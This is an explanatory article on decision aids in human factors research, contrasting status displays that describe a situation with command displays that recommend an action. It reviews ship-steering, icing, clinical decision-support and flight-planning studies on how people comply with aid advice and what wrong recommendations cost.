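# Command displays and status displays: decision aids that recommend an action, and what they cost when the advice is wrong

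## What status displays and command displays are

A decision aid is a system that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. Pilots, ship's officers, doctors, judges and air-defence crews all use such aids. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call an aid that only describes the situation a status display and one that recommends an action a command display.

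Two ships are on converging courses, and an officer on one of them looks at a screen that reads "closest approach 150 metres, in six minutes". This is a status display. The officer still has to decide whether 150 metres is too close, whether the rules of the sea oblige her ship or the other one to give way, and which way to turn. If the screen reads "turn right 30 degrees" instead, it is a command display. Despite the name, a command display gives a recommendation, which the officer can refuse. In some settings the recommendation comes close to a real order, as when an airliner's collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb.

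Aviation researchers were using both terms by 1992, when Andre and Wickens, in *Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems*, had people perform a flight-control task while responding to an indicator in either a command or a status format. The status format worked better when people had to say aloud what state the system was in. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared the two formats with pilots in simulated icing. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, brought the terms to the US Navy. They also passed on an explanation of the 1992 result, that someone who sees only a command has to reason backwards from the response to the state that called for it.

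Hutchins and colleagues define a command display slightly more narrowly, as one that shows the user what to do but not why. Whether a display gives reasons is better treated as a separate property, since a designer can print reasons beside "turn right" without changing the recommended action. One module of their own system gives both a recommendation and the reasons for it. It shows possible responses to an approaching aircraft, such as a warning or radar jamming, as labeled bars on a scale of distance. Each bar spans the distances at which that response would work, and a moving pointer marks the aircraft's current distance, so the officer can see what to do and why to do it now.

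### Four stages, and the degree of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the path from noticing something to acting on it into four stages, any of which a machine can take over:

1. Acquiring information: the radar picks up the other ship.
2. Analysing it: a computer works out how close the two ships will pass.
3. Selecting an action: the computer compares the possible turns and picks one.
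4. Carrying it out: the autopilot moves the rudder.

Status displays belong to the analysis stage and command displays to the selection stage. The same stages apply in a hospital, where one machine may flag abnormal symptoms, another may combine them into a diagnosis, a third may recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump may deliver the drug.

The degree of automation ranks aids by how much of this work they do for the user. An aid ranks higher if it reaches a later stage or does more within a stage. At the selection stage, for example, an aid that offers the officer four possible turns does less than an aid that offers one. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, make the same distinction as the one between status and command displays. They assign a higher degree of automation to an aid that advises what to do about a diagnosis than to one that only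 diagnoses.

The ranking gives an order but no distances, so it can't show that a command display is "twice as automated" as a status display. It can't order some pairs at all. For example, one medical program might settle the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment open, while another gives a sketchy diagnosis and a long list of treatments. The first program does more at an earlier stage and the second reaches a later stage, and the scheme has no rule for weighing one against the other.

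### What a command adds to an estimate

An aid needs a rule for acting to get from "150 metres" to "turn right 30 degrees". One such rule is the convention that the ship which gives way should pass behind the other, usually by turning right. The aid also needs a way to weigh outcomes, because a wide turn increases the distance between the ships but causes delay, and somebody has to decide how much delay a given distance is worth.

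Caskade, the aid that Pharmer and colleagues tested on psychology students steering a simulated ship, has all of these parts. It gives a left turn and a right turn three penalties each, on a scale from 0 to 1: for passing too close, for straying from the original heading, and for going against the collision regulations, which favour the right turn. It then adds the penalties with equal weight and recommends the turn with the smaller total.

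The table uses invented numbers to show how such a sum can go wrong. The top row has no errors. Each later row changes one thing, which flips the recommendation to the wrong side. The penalties are listed in the order distance, heading, regulations.

| What the aid gets wrong | Right turn | Left turn | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.2 | Right |
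| The estimate: a bad position reading makes the right turn look closer than it is | 1.0 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.3 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.2 | Left |
| The rule: the program ignores a regulation that applies | 0.7 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2 | Left |
| The weighing: distance counts double when it should count once | 1.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.7 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.3 | Left |

An officer who sees only "turn left" cannot tell whether any of these mistakes led to the advice, or which one. A status display that gives the passing distance can be wrong only in its estimate of that distance.

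Commands are not necessarily wrong more often than status displays, because a command is coarse and can still be right when the estimate behind it is slightly off. If the true passing distance is 250 metres, a status display that reads 150 is wrong, but "turn right" may still be good advice. When the aid leaves out the rule and the weighing, the officer has to supply them under time pressure, and may do it worse than the program would.

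### Hard cases

Many real displays look like a mix of status and command displays. Most can be sorted by whether the output would change if the estimate stayed the same but the rule or the weighing changed. If it would, the aid is recommending an action.

A program that reports "scurvy" is a status display, because it would still report "scurvy" if doctors found a better treatment than vitamin C. But vitamin C is the only accepted treatment, so the step from diagnosis to prescription is short, and a wrong diagnosis does almost as much damage as a wrong prescription. The distinction between status and command displays therefore matters less here than it does at sea.

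American regulators have struggled with the related question of whether software that gives a single recommendation is a medical device. A 2016 law excluded some decision-support software from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that the software supports or provides "recommendations" to a health professional. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read this to mean that software which gave one selected answer, rather than a list of options, was a device. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that the agency often saw a single recommendation as closer to a definitive diagnosis. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the January 2026 version drops that language and allows for cases in which only one option is clinically appropriate. But Covington's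 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA kept its reading of the statute and only chooses not to enforce it against such single answers. National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

The FDA's condition depends on how many answers the software leaves open, whereas the status–command distinction depends on whether the answer concerns the patient's state or what to do about it. Under both versions of the guidance, a "specific" diagnosis therefore fails the condition just as a specific treatment directive does.

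A ranked list of treatments is a weak kind of command display. It is a command display because a change in how the program weighs side effects against survival would reorder the list. It works at the selection stage but leaves the user more to do there than a single recommendation would, since several answers remain open, which counted in its favour under the 2022 guidance. Shuffling the list would weaken it further, though even a shuffled list depends on some rule about which treatments to include.

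Risk scores are harder to classify. National Law Review relays an FDA example of software that estimates the longer-term risk of death and complications after a lung transplant. A bare percentage like this is a status display. Suppose, though, that an official body has set a cut-off for a preventive drug: treat anyone whose risk of the disease is above 10%. That cut-off depends on how the benefit of treatment is weighed against the harm. Write *p* for the risk, *B* for the benefit of treating someone who would have fallen ill, and *H* for the harm of treating someone who would not. Treatment does more good than harm on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*). A 10% cut-off is therefore right only if the benefit is nine times the harm. Adding "above treatment threshold" to a screen that reads "14%" builds this weighing into the display and makes it in effect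 a command display, even though it isn't phrased as an instruction.

Labels such as "high risk" fall somewhere between status and command displays. The Navy system that Hutchins and colleagues describe labels each aircraft or ship a threat or a non-threat, and they class all its modules as status displays. That seems fair, since "threat" describes the contact and "engage" would be the command. Still, someone had to decide how suspicious a contact must look before the label changes, and that decision depends on how harmful it would be to miss an attack compared with wrongly labeling a contact a threat. The claim that a status display can be wrong only in its estimate is therefore strictly true of measurements and probabilities, but only roughly true of labels.

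A fire alarm that everyone in a building knows to mean "evacuate" is a command display. The detector measures smoke, and the bell would be a status display if people took it to mean only that smoke had been detected. Because they take it to mean "leave", the alarm can give wrong advice, for example when there is a toxic cloud outside and people are safer indoors. A control-room panel that reads "smoke, third floor, detector 12" reports the same event as a status. The alarm does not fit the test above neatly, because the building's managers could change the policy from "leave" to "stay put" and the bell would ring exactly as before. The meaning people attach to the bell would have to change, so the test should be applied to that meaning.

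### Following advice, rejecting it and trusting it

Reliability is the share of cases in which an aid's output is correct. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, Caskade recommended the right direction on 28 of the 32 trials that called for a turn, a reliability of 87.5%. A status display can be checked by measuring how far apart the ships passed, but for a command someone must first define the correct action. Pharmer and colleagues defined it by the combined score for distance, heading and regulations. In their second experiment, students who followed the deliberately wrong advice passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels on average, while students who rejected it passed at about 21. The advice apparently did not bring the ships closer together, so whether it counts as wrong depends on how the correct action is defined.

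Compliance means doing what the aid recommends, whatever the person's motive and whether or not the advice is correct. A student who would have turned right anyway still counts as complying with "turn right".

Overreliance is accepting the aid's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these misuse and disuse, and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Both were common in the first Caskade experiment, where students followed 68% of the wrong turn recommendations and only 72% of the correct ones. The average student accepted nearly three wrong recommendations and rejected about eight correct ones. When an aid is mostly right, underreliance can easily be the more frequent mistake, even if each case of overreliance does more harm. Much of the underreliance involved left turns, which went against the regulations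 the students had learned. They rejected 39% of the correct advice to turn left and 18% of the correct advice to turn right.

A commission error is a wrong action taken because the aid advised it. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA, with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

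Skitka's definition of a commission error covers responses to false warnings as well as false directives, so a status display can lead to one too. But a status display leaves the user to decide what action to take, which gives them at least one more chance to stop.

Trust is the user's attitude towards the aid, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Studies show that it is distinct from compliance. Pharmer and colleagues asked students to rate their trust in Caskade on a ten-point scale and found a correlation of 0.45 with compliance. Squaring that gives about 0.2, so differences in trust accounted for roughly a fifth of the differences in compliance. The correlations in their second experiment were higher, at 0.59 and 0.67, but trust still accounted for less than half of the variation. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant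 correlation between how much individuals trusted an aid and how much they depended on it.

An overworked officer may follow an aid she distrusts because she has no time to do the calculation herself, while another may think highly of the aid but overrule it because he is confident in his own judgment. The students in Skitka's study believed the aid's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect.

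## How much recommendations help when they are right

People put up with an aid that is sometimes wrong because it is usually right and saves them work. A command such as "Turn right 30 degrees" spares a ship's officer from comparing the possible turns, or at least gives her an answer to check.

A correct recommendation helps more when time is short. With twenty minutes, the officer can compare the turns herself and will probably reach the same answer, but with forty seconds she may have to guess if she doesn't follow the advice. A recommendation also helps more when the factors conflict. She doesn't need a computer to choose a turn that is better for distance, delay and the rules. But if a turn gains distance and breaks a rule, she has to weigh one against the other, and a program that has already done this saves her more work.

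Correct advice can also improve only those decisions that the user would otherwise get wrong. If a user gets a share *u* of decisions right alone, and correct advice fixes a share *c* of the mistakes she would otherwise make and causes no new ones, her accuracy rises by (1 − *u*)*c*. An officer who is right 85% of the time alone can gain at most 15 percentage points, however good the aid is. A doctor who forgets a useful drug for most of the patients who need it could gain far more, but only if she acts on the advice.

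### Choosing between two vehicles

Recommendations usually come with other information, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated them in an experiment with 142 students. In each of 120 simulated missions, a student chose between two uninhabited vehicles (drones, ground vehicles or boats). Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could spot it, and lower scores were better.

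The weights on these scores changed from mission to mission. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, a student could manage by comparing the vehicles on one score, while weights of 40%, 30% and 30% took more thought. The map also showed conditions such as traffic, which changed a vehicle's score only if they lay on its route. Suppose one vehicle has a travel time of 20 and another 25, but traffic on the first one's route adds 10. A student who overlooks the traffic will wrongly think the first vehicle is faster. The students had 60 seconds for each choice.

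In half of the missions the aid recommended a vehicle, which appeared enlarged and outlined in yellow. Gegoff and colleagues also split the students into three groups:

- 46 students saw only the raw scores, the weights and the map.
- 48 students also saw bar charts of the scores, which the aid had adjusted for conditions on the route.
- 48 students saw the same charts with each adjustment marked, so that they could tell what the aid had taken into account and by how much.

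The charts are a status display.

The aid recommended the better vehicle on 82.5% of the missions. On the others, it recommended the wrong one because it had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. The charts contained the same kinds of errors, whether or not they came with a recommendation.

Students chose correctly on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. They also made correct choices faster with a recommendation, in 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4. They rated the system as slightly more usable (61.5 against 58.5 out of 100), but did not report less workload or more trust.

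These gains are modest, but there wasn't much room for larger ones. The students were already right more often than the aid, so following every recommendation would have lowered their accuracy to 82.5%. To reach 89%, they must have rejected at least 37% of the wrong advice, even if they accepted all the correct advice. If they rejected all the wrong advice, they accepted about 87% of the correct advice. Their accuracy when the advice was right was therefore between 87% and 100%. Assuming they would have got 85% of those missions right without a recommendation, correct advice raised their accuracy by 2 to 15 percentage points. The students also used less than a third of the time they had, so the experiment did not create the time pressure under which a recommendation should help most.

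The table splits the accuracy figures by whether students saw the charts. The two approximate figures are estimates from the averages and effect sizes that Gegoff and colleagues report.

| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores only | about 84% | about 86% |
| Raw scores and charts | 86% | 91% |

The charts raised accuracy significantly only when a recommendation came with them. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the reverse because they expected people to study the information harder, and get more out of it, if they had to decide for themselves. The evidence against their prediction is weak, because a direct test found no significant interaction between the charts and the recommendation (p = .28). The difference between the two columns may therefore be due to chance.

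The timings don't quite fit the idea that a recommendation saves people from comparing the vehicles. Students with charts made their correct choices in 17.0 seconds with a recommendation and 18.9 without. Judging from the overall averages, students without charts took about 14 seconds either way, although a recommendation should have saved them the most work. They may have compared the vehicles anyway and used the recommendation as a second opinion. That would have been sensible, since the experimenters had told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The interaction was again not significant (p = .09).

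In the table, students were right about 86% of the time whether they had a recommendation without charts or charts without a recommendation. In early laboratory comparisons by Crocoll and Coury and by Sarter and Schroeder, both kinds of display also helped when they were accurate. A later meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, however, found that routine performance tends to improve as the degree of automation rises. Even so, the case for a recommendation is stronger when people would otherwise have no aid, or when it is added to a status display, than when it replaces an equally accurate status display.

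Recommendations had one small drawback in this experiment. After each choice, students with charts had three seconds to judge whether the aid's information had been accurate. They judged correctly on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. Gegoff and colleagues think this suggests that people examine information more closely when they don't get a recommendation. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. It might be larger at work, because students in the experiment had to judge the information every time and immediately learned whether they were right. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that real operators may get no such feedback, and that their students were novices doing a simplified task.

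### Recommendations to doctors

Unlike these students, doctors often have much room to improve, because they leave out tests and drugs that guidelines call for. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials of systems meant to reduce such omissions, including some paper-based systems. The trials covered about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. The system significantly improved practice in 68% of the trials, and Kawamoto and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the successful systems.

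One of the paper's 15 candidate features was whether the system gave a recommendation or only an assessment, which is the difference between a command display and a status display. In the paper's example, an assessment is that the patient is at high risk of coronary artery disease, and a recommendation adds that the doctor should start a beta blocker. Systems that gave recommendations had a success rate 35 percentage points higher than those that gave only assessments, with a confidence interval from 8 to 58 points.

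Recommendations still predicted success in a regression that took other features into account (P = 0.0187). So did giving advice automatically, giving it at the time and place of the decision, and generating it by computer. Of the 32 systems that had all four features, 30 succeeded. Kawamoto and colleagues suggest that these features work by making advice easier to get and act on. Neither stronger wording nor more specific recommendations made systems much more effective.

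Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, argued that this regression tested too many features for the amount of data it had. Kawamoto and colleagues had tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, of which only 23 were failures. With so few failures, some features will correlate with them by chance. Roshanov and colleagues applied a rule of thumb that a model needs ten failures for every feature it tests. Fifteen features would then need 150 failures, or about 460 studies at the failure rate in these trials. A looser rule of five failures per feature would still require about 230 studies.

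The result for recommendations also looks weaker after a rough correction for the number of tests. Someone who tests 15 irrelevant features at the usual 0.05 threshold has about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" result, if the tests are independent. Dividing 0.05 by 15 gives a threshold of about 0.0033, which the result for recommendations does not meet. The result for automatic advice easily meets it, with a P value below 0.00001.

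But automatic advice no longer predicted success when Roshanov and colleagues analysed 162 trials. The two reviews also disagreed about systems built into electronic charts or order forms. Kawamoto and colleagues had found that these succeeded more often than stand-alone systems. In the larger analysis, the built-in systems' odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 0.37 times those of other systems, perhaps because doctors who see many alerts on the same screen start to ignore them.

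Neither finding shows that Kawamoto and colleagues were wrong about recommendations, because Roshanov and colleagues did not test that feature. They left out systems that only summarised patient information, so they had few or no status displays to compare with command displays. Of the 23 features they did test, the closest was help with carrying out the advice, such as an order button beside it. If recommendations work by saving effort, such a button should help too. The odds ratio for this feature was 0.77, which suggests slight harm, but the confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.93, so the true effect could be a large harm or a large benefit.

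Other reviews have linked recommendations with success, but they too compare systems that differ in many ways. A system that recommends flu vaccinations, for example, has an easier task than one that assesses chest pain, and would probably succeed more often whatever its format. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* may also have missed relevant trials, according to a structured summary in the Database of Abstracts of Reviews of Effects. In *The road to effective clinical decision support*, an editorial published with the larger analysis, Lobach (2013) wrote that knowledge of what makes these systems effective "may have taken a step backwards".

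### What counts as success

A trial of a system that recommends beta blockers usually counts how many patients get them. That count measures compliance, and a higher count means better care only if the advice was right, which the trial assumes. If the system recommended the wrong drug and doctors prescribed it, the count would rise too. The measure also favours command displays over status displays, because when a doctor reads a risk assessment and reasonably decides against the drug, that decision counts as a failure of the system.

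Trials found improvements in patients' health much less often. In an earlier series of reviews by Roshanov and colleagues, between 52% and 64% of studies showed better processes of care, such as more tests ordered or drugs prescribed. Only 15% to 31% of the studies that measured effects on patients found an improvement, typically in a stand-in for health such as blood pressure.

This gap could appear even if the advice was good, because health takes longer to change than prescriptions do and depends on whether patients take their pills. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings*, another review, accepts that a process measure can be good when solid evidence supports it. But it argues that researchers should measure patients' health more often, or at least confirm that the process they count leads to better health.

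Success in these reviews is also little guide to the size of the benefit, because a trial could succeed with a small but statistically significant improvement. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) estimated the size of improvements in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. According to SPS, a medicines advice service in the British NHS, their review of 108 studies with about 1.2 million participants found that most systems brought small to moderate improvements in the care they targeted, and small changes in patients' health. These findings are for decision support in general, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from telling doctors what to do.

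### The same page with and without a recommendation

Roshanov and colleagues point out that the best way to measure how much a feature helps is to compare a system that has it with the same system without it. *Point-of-Service Reminders for Prescribing Cardiovascular Medications* (2005) reports a trial of almost exactly this kind in Southern California at Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan. On the morning of an appointment, the plan faxed the doctor a one-page summary of the patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results. The researchers selected patients who qualified for an ACE inhibitor, which lowers blood pressure, or a statin, which lowers cholesterol, but weren't taking it. For a random half of these patients, the page included an extra line such as "high CVD risk: start lisinopril" (CVD is cardiovascular disease, and lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor).

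The control page was mainly a status display, and the other page added a command. Both could also carry unrelated recommendations, such as ordering a blood test. The designers assumed that doctors already knew the guidelines but sometimes forgot to apply them, so the command worked more as a reminder than as new information.

The recommendation made very little difference. Patients received an ACE inhibitor or a close substitute after 7.1% of first visits with the recommendation and 5.7% without it, a barely statistically significant difference (P = 0.048). For statins, the rates were 8.1% and 7.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined the two drugs and adjusted for factors such as the number of visits, the recommendation raised the odds of a prescription by 19%, or about one extra prescription per hundred visits. They had planned the trial around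 a rise from 15% to 20%.

There was plenty of room for improvement here, unlike in the vehicle experiment. In the formula above, *u* was 5.7% for ACE inhibitors, so the recommendation could in principle have added 94 percentage points. It added 1.4, which makes *c* about 1.5%. The gain was small because doctors rarely acted on the advice.

Some recipients may never have read the fax, even though 93% of the faxes reached the targeted machines. Low use is a common problem with decision support. According to results quoted by Healthcare Economist, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found an average uptake of 34%, and only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies reported uptake at all.

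The study may also have underestimated the effect, because it randomised patients rather than doctors. The same doctor could see a recommendation for one patient and a plain page for the next. A doctor who had just read "start lisinopril" might well have thought of it again for the second patient, which would raise the rate in the control group.

The best explanation, though, may be that much of the advice did not suit the visit. The researchers reviewed the charts of 50 patients who qualified for an ACE inhibitor but had not received one despite the recommendation. They judged that 17 of the visits were missed opportunities and that the lack of a prescription was understandable in the other 33. Some patients had come for an endoscopy or a pacemaker check, and one already had low blood pressure.

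The advice was correct under the guideline for all 50 patients, but in most of these visits the doctor had good reason not to follow it that day. The researchers calculate that if the same were true of two thirds of all the visits without a prescription, excluding those visits would raise the response to the ACE inhibitor recommendation from 7.1% to 18%. The same correction would put the control group at about 15%, so the recommendation would still add only about three percentage points.

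## Wrong advice in flight and military-task experiments

Nobody can deliberately give doctors bad advice about real patients, so medical trials provide little evidence about what happens when a recommendation is wrong. In a simulator, experimenters can choose beforehand when the aid will be wrong, then compare the people who see the wrong output with a group that has no aid. Some people would make the same mistake without the advice, so experimenters need the unaided group to measure how much harm the advice did.

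### Ice on the wing or the tail

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The airflow breaks away from its upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. Ice changes the shape of the wing, so it stalls at a shallower angle and a higher speed than the pilot expects. Pilots recover by lowering the nose and adding power.

The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, usually pushes down, which keeps the nose from dropping. If ice makes the tailplane stall, the downward push weakens and the nose falls. The pilot then has to pull the nose up and retract the flaps, the wing panels extended for landing, because they can add to the load on the tail. Lowering the nose would worsen the tailplane stall, just as pulling up would worsen a stall of the main wing.

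An aid that reports ice in the wrong place can do serious damage in either format. The wording in this table is invented.

| Where the ice is | Wrong status display | Wrong command display | If the pilot acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | "Ice on tail" | "Raise nose, retract flaps" | The wing stalls more deeply |
| Tail | "Ice on wing" | "Lower nose, add power" | The tail stall gets worse |

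*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an icing survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom said they detect and diagnose ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see every surface, particularly the tailplane, and they see even less at night. Bragg and colleagues were developing a system that would estimate the effect of ice from the way the aircraft was flying, and they needed to know how to present its output.

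Sarter and Schroeder tested both kinds of display with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The status display showed where the ice was, and the command display showed how to respond to it. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time. Sarter and Schroeder also varied when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

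Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was especially large with the command display and with unfamiliar icing. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates for the two displays combined:

| | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate aid | 18% |
| Inaccurate aid | 89% |

The aid prevented 12 stalls per hundred approaches when it was accurate and caused 59 when it was inaccurate. If these rates held across all the approaches, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time would have stalled on about 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30% without the aid.

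The figures combine the displays, so they don't show how much worse the command display was. But a wrong status display can't have been harmless. Assuming each display contributed equally to the 89% average, nearly 80% of the status group must have stalled, even if every pilot with a wrong command did.

When wrong, "lower nose" did more harm than "ice on wing", even though the first follows directly from the second, possibly because the pilots had other evidence about where the ice was. Ice on the wing tends to shake the whole airframe, while ice on the tail tends to shake the controls. A pilot who reads "ice on wing" and feels the control column shaking can notice the conflict directly. A pilot who reads "lower nose" must first work out that this implies ice on the wing. Hutchins and colleagues described this kind of backward reasoning in connection with naval displays.

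This explanation also fits the result for unfamiliar icing. A pilot with little or no experience of ice on the tail is less likely to recognise how it feels, so she has less evidence of her own to check the display against. The explanation is still a guess, because a pilot in a hurry might also follow a command without thinking about where the ice is.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, thought a command display might be better for an urgent problem "such as a stall", even if it sometimes led to the wrong action. They favoured a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot had more time.

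These conditions conflict in the case the experiment simulated. A stall on approach is urgent, and a wrong response close to the ground could kill everyone on board. The stall rates above give little support for using commands in that case, at least with an aid that is wrong as often as this one.

With nine pilots in each group, one unusually good or bad pilot could noticeably change a group's average. Having each pilot fly 20 approaches helps less than it seems to, because a pilot who misunderstands tailplane icing on one approach will probably misunderstand it on the next. The direction of the result is more believable than its exact size. Sarter's group later ran a follow-up in which pilots also saw the aid's confidence level.

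### When people had both displays

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had four groups, 32 people in all, identify aircraft with either no aid, a status display, a recommendation or both. When the aid was wrong, its errors affected the status-only group least. Adding status information to the recommendation did not protect people from those errors.

The group with both displays had all the information that the status-only group had, so the added recommendation is the most likely cause of its worse performance. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only eight people, and a few careless participants in the group with both displays could have produced much of the difference.

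Suppose an air-defence aid mistakes an airliner for a bomber. The status line reads "hostile" and the recommendation reads "engage". The two lines agree only because the aid derived the second from the first. An operator who treats them as independent evidence will be more confident than she should be.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an aid correctly identifies 80% of aircraft as hostile or friendly and always recommends the action that fits its identification. The identification and recommendation always agree, so the chance that they are wrong is 20%, the same as for the identification alone. If two independent aids were each right 80% of the time, both would be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agreed, the chance of an error would be 0.04/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%. A user who mistakes one aid's two outputs for those of two independent aids will therefore underestimate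 the risk by a factor of more than three.

Users should do better if the status line is right and only the recommendation is wrong. If the screen reads "friendly" and "engage", anyone who compares the two lines can see that they conflict. But the user has to work out what "friendly" implies and check it against the recommendation, which is the effort the recommendation was supposed to save. A status display beside a command protects only the users who make this check, and people often don't.

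The result is compatible with Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle experiment, in which students chose best when they had both charts and a recommendation. Their result averages trials with right and wrong advice, and most of the advice was right. Adding a recommendation to a status display can improve choices on average while making the aid's errors more damaging.

### Choosing targets with more and less reliable aids

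In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen people play commanders who decided which friendly unit should fire on which enemy unit. An information aid helped them with the facts they needed, much as a status display would. Three decision aids recommended what to do and differed in how far they narrowed the choice. The researchers set the aids to be right either 60% or 80% of the time.

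People worked faster with correct output from the aids than with no aid. When the aids were 80% reliable, the more realistic of the two levels, a mistake reduced accuracy more with any of the three decision aids than with the information aid. Mistakes by the less reliable aids reduced accuracy with both kinds, so the information aid's advantage was less clear.

People may have come to rely on the 80% decision aids because they were usually right, and been more cautious with the 60% aids. That would explain why the gap between decision and information aids didn't widen as the aids got worse, but not why the 60% information aid's errors also did harm. Perhaps people who doubted a distance on the screen had no time to measure it themselves, while those who doubted a recommendation could still compare the units.

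In a related experiment, people did a simulated battlefield task for 10 or 30 minutes. Unreliable decision aids again reduced the accuracy of their choices more than unreliable information aids did. This agreement is encouraging, but success in both tasks depends on choosing quickly among targets on a screen, so the two experiments provide less independent support than the icing experiment, which used professional pilots and a different kind of decision.

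### Whether the errors were equally serious

A comparison between displays can be misleading even if both are wrong equally often. Suppose the best unit to fire on a target is the nearest one, and the two candidates are 4 and 7 kilometres away. An information aid that shows the first distance as 5 kilometres is wrong, but the user will still choose the right unit. Any error by a decision aid means that it has recommended the unit 7 kilometres away. If experimenters count both as one error, the information aid will look safer partly because some of its errors don't matter.

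Experimenters can avoid this by planting only errors that would change the best action. The icing experiment nearly meets this condition, because the location of the ice determines the response. When the ice is on the tail, the status "ice on wing" is about as wrong as the command "lower nose". An aid that identifies aircraft can also meet the condition if every hostile aircraft calls for one response and every friendly aircraft for another. In a task with many possible distances, experimenters have to choose the errors more carefully.

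Giving both displays the same error rate can also bias a comparison against command displays, because a command can still be right when the estimate behind it is slightly off. With the same sensor, a real command display might be wrong 5% of the time and a status display 15%. An experiment that makes both wrong on 20% of trials removes this advantage.

Some experiments derive the command from a wrong status, so that the command would be correct if the status were true. These experiments leave out errors in the rule or weighing the aid uses to choose an action. They measure how the display format affects people who receive the same mistake, but not the total harm from replacing one display with another.

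The error rates are also unrealistically high. An airline would be very unlikely to install an aid that was wrong on three approaches in ten. Such frequent errors exaggerate how often bad advice would harm users. They may also make users warier than they would be in a real cockpit, where an aid could work for months before its first serious mistake, so the experiments may underestimate the damage each error does. Skitka's students, whose aid was rarely wrong, followed most of its wrong directives.

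### A poor route between two storms

In one experiment, the bad advice came from a real weakness in the planning program. Layton, Smith and McCoy had 30 airline pilots plan detours around thunderstorms (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994). The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about half of a three-hour session learning to use the program, then worked through four cases.

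Ten pilots drew every route themselves by clicking on points on a map, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that stayed within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as a case began, although they could still ask for others or draw their own. They were told in the instructions that they could reject the suggestion.

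All three groups could look at the same weather maps, so the experiment compares a status display alone with the same display plus a recommendation, given either on request or automatically.

In the third case, the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The pilots had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio. Thunderstorms rose to 43,000 feet, but their aircraft could reach only 33,000. The computer suggested an eastern detour because the forecast showed a path there without turbulence or rain. But this path ran between two severe storms that could have grown and merged. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it did not account for the chance that the storms would move or grow. If a pilot asked for a route and allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer suggested a western detour, which Layton and colleagues considered much better.

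The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice. In the second case, the northern route was faster and used less fuel.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third case: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second case: chose the better northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |

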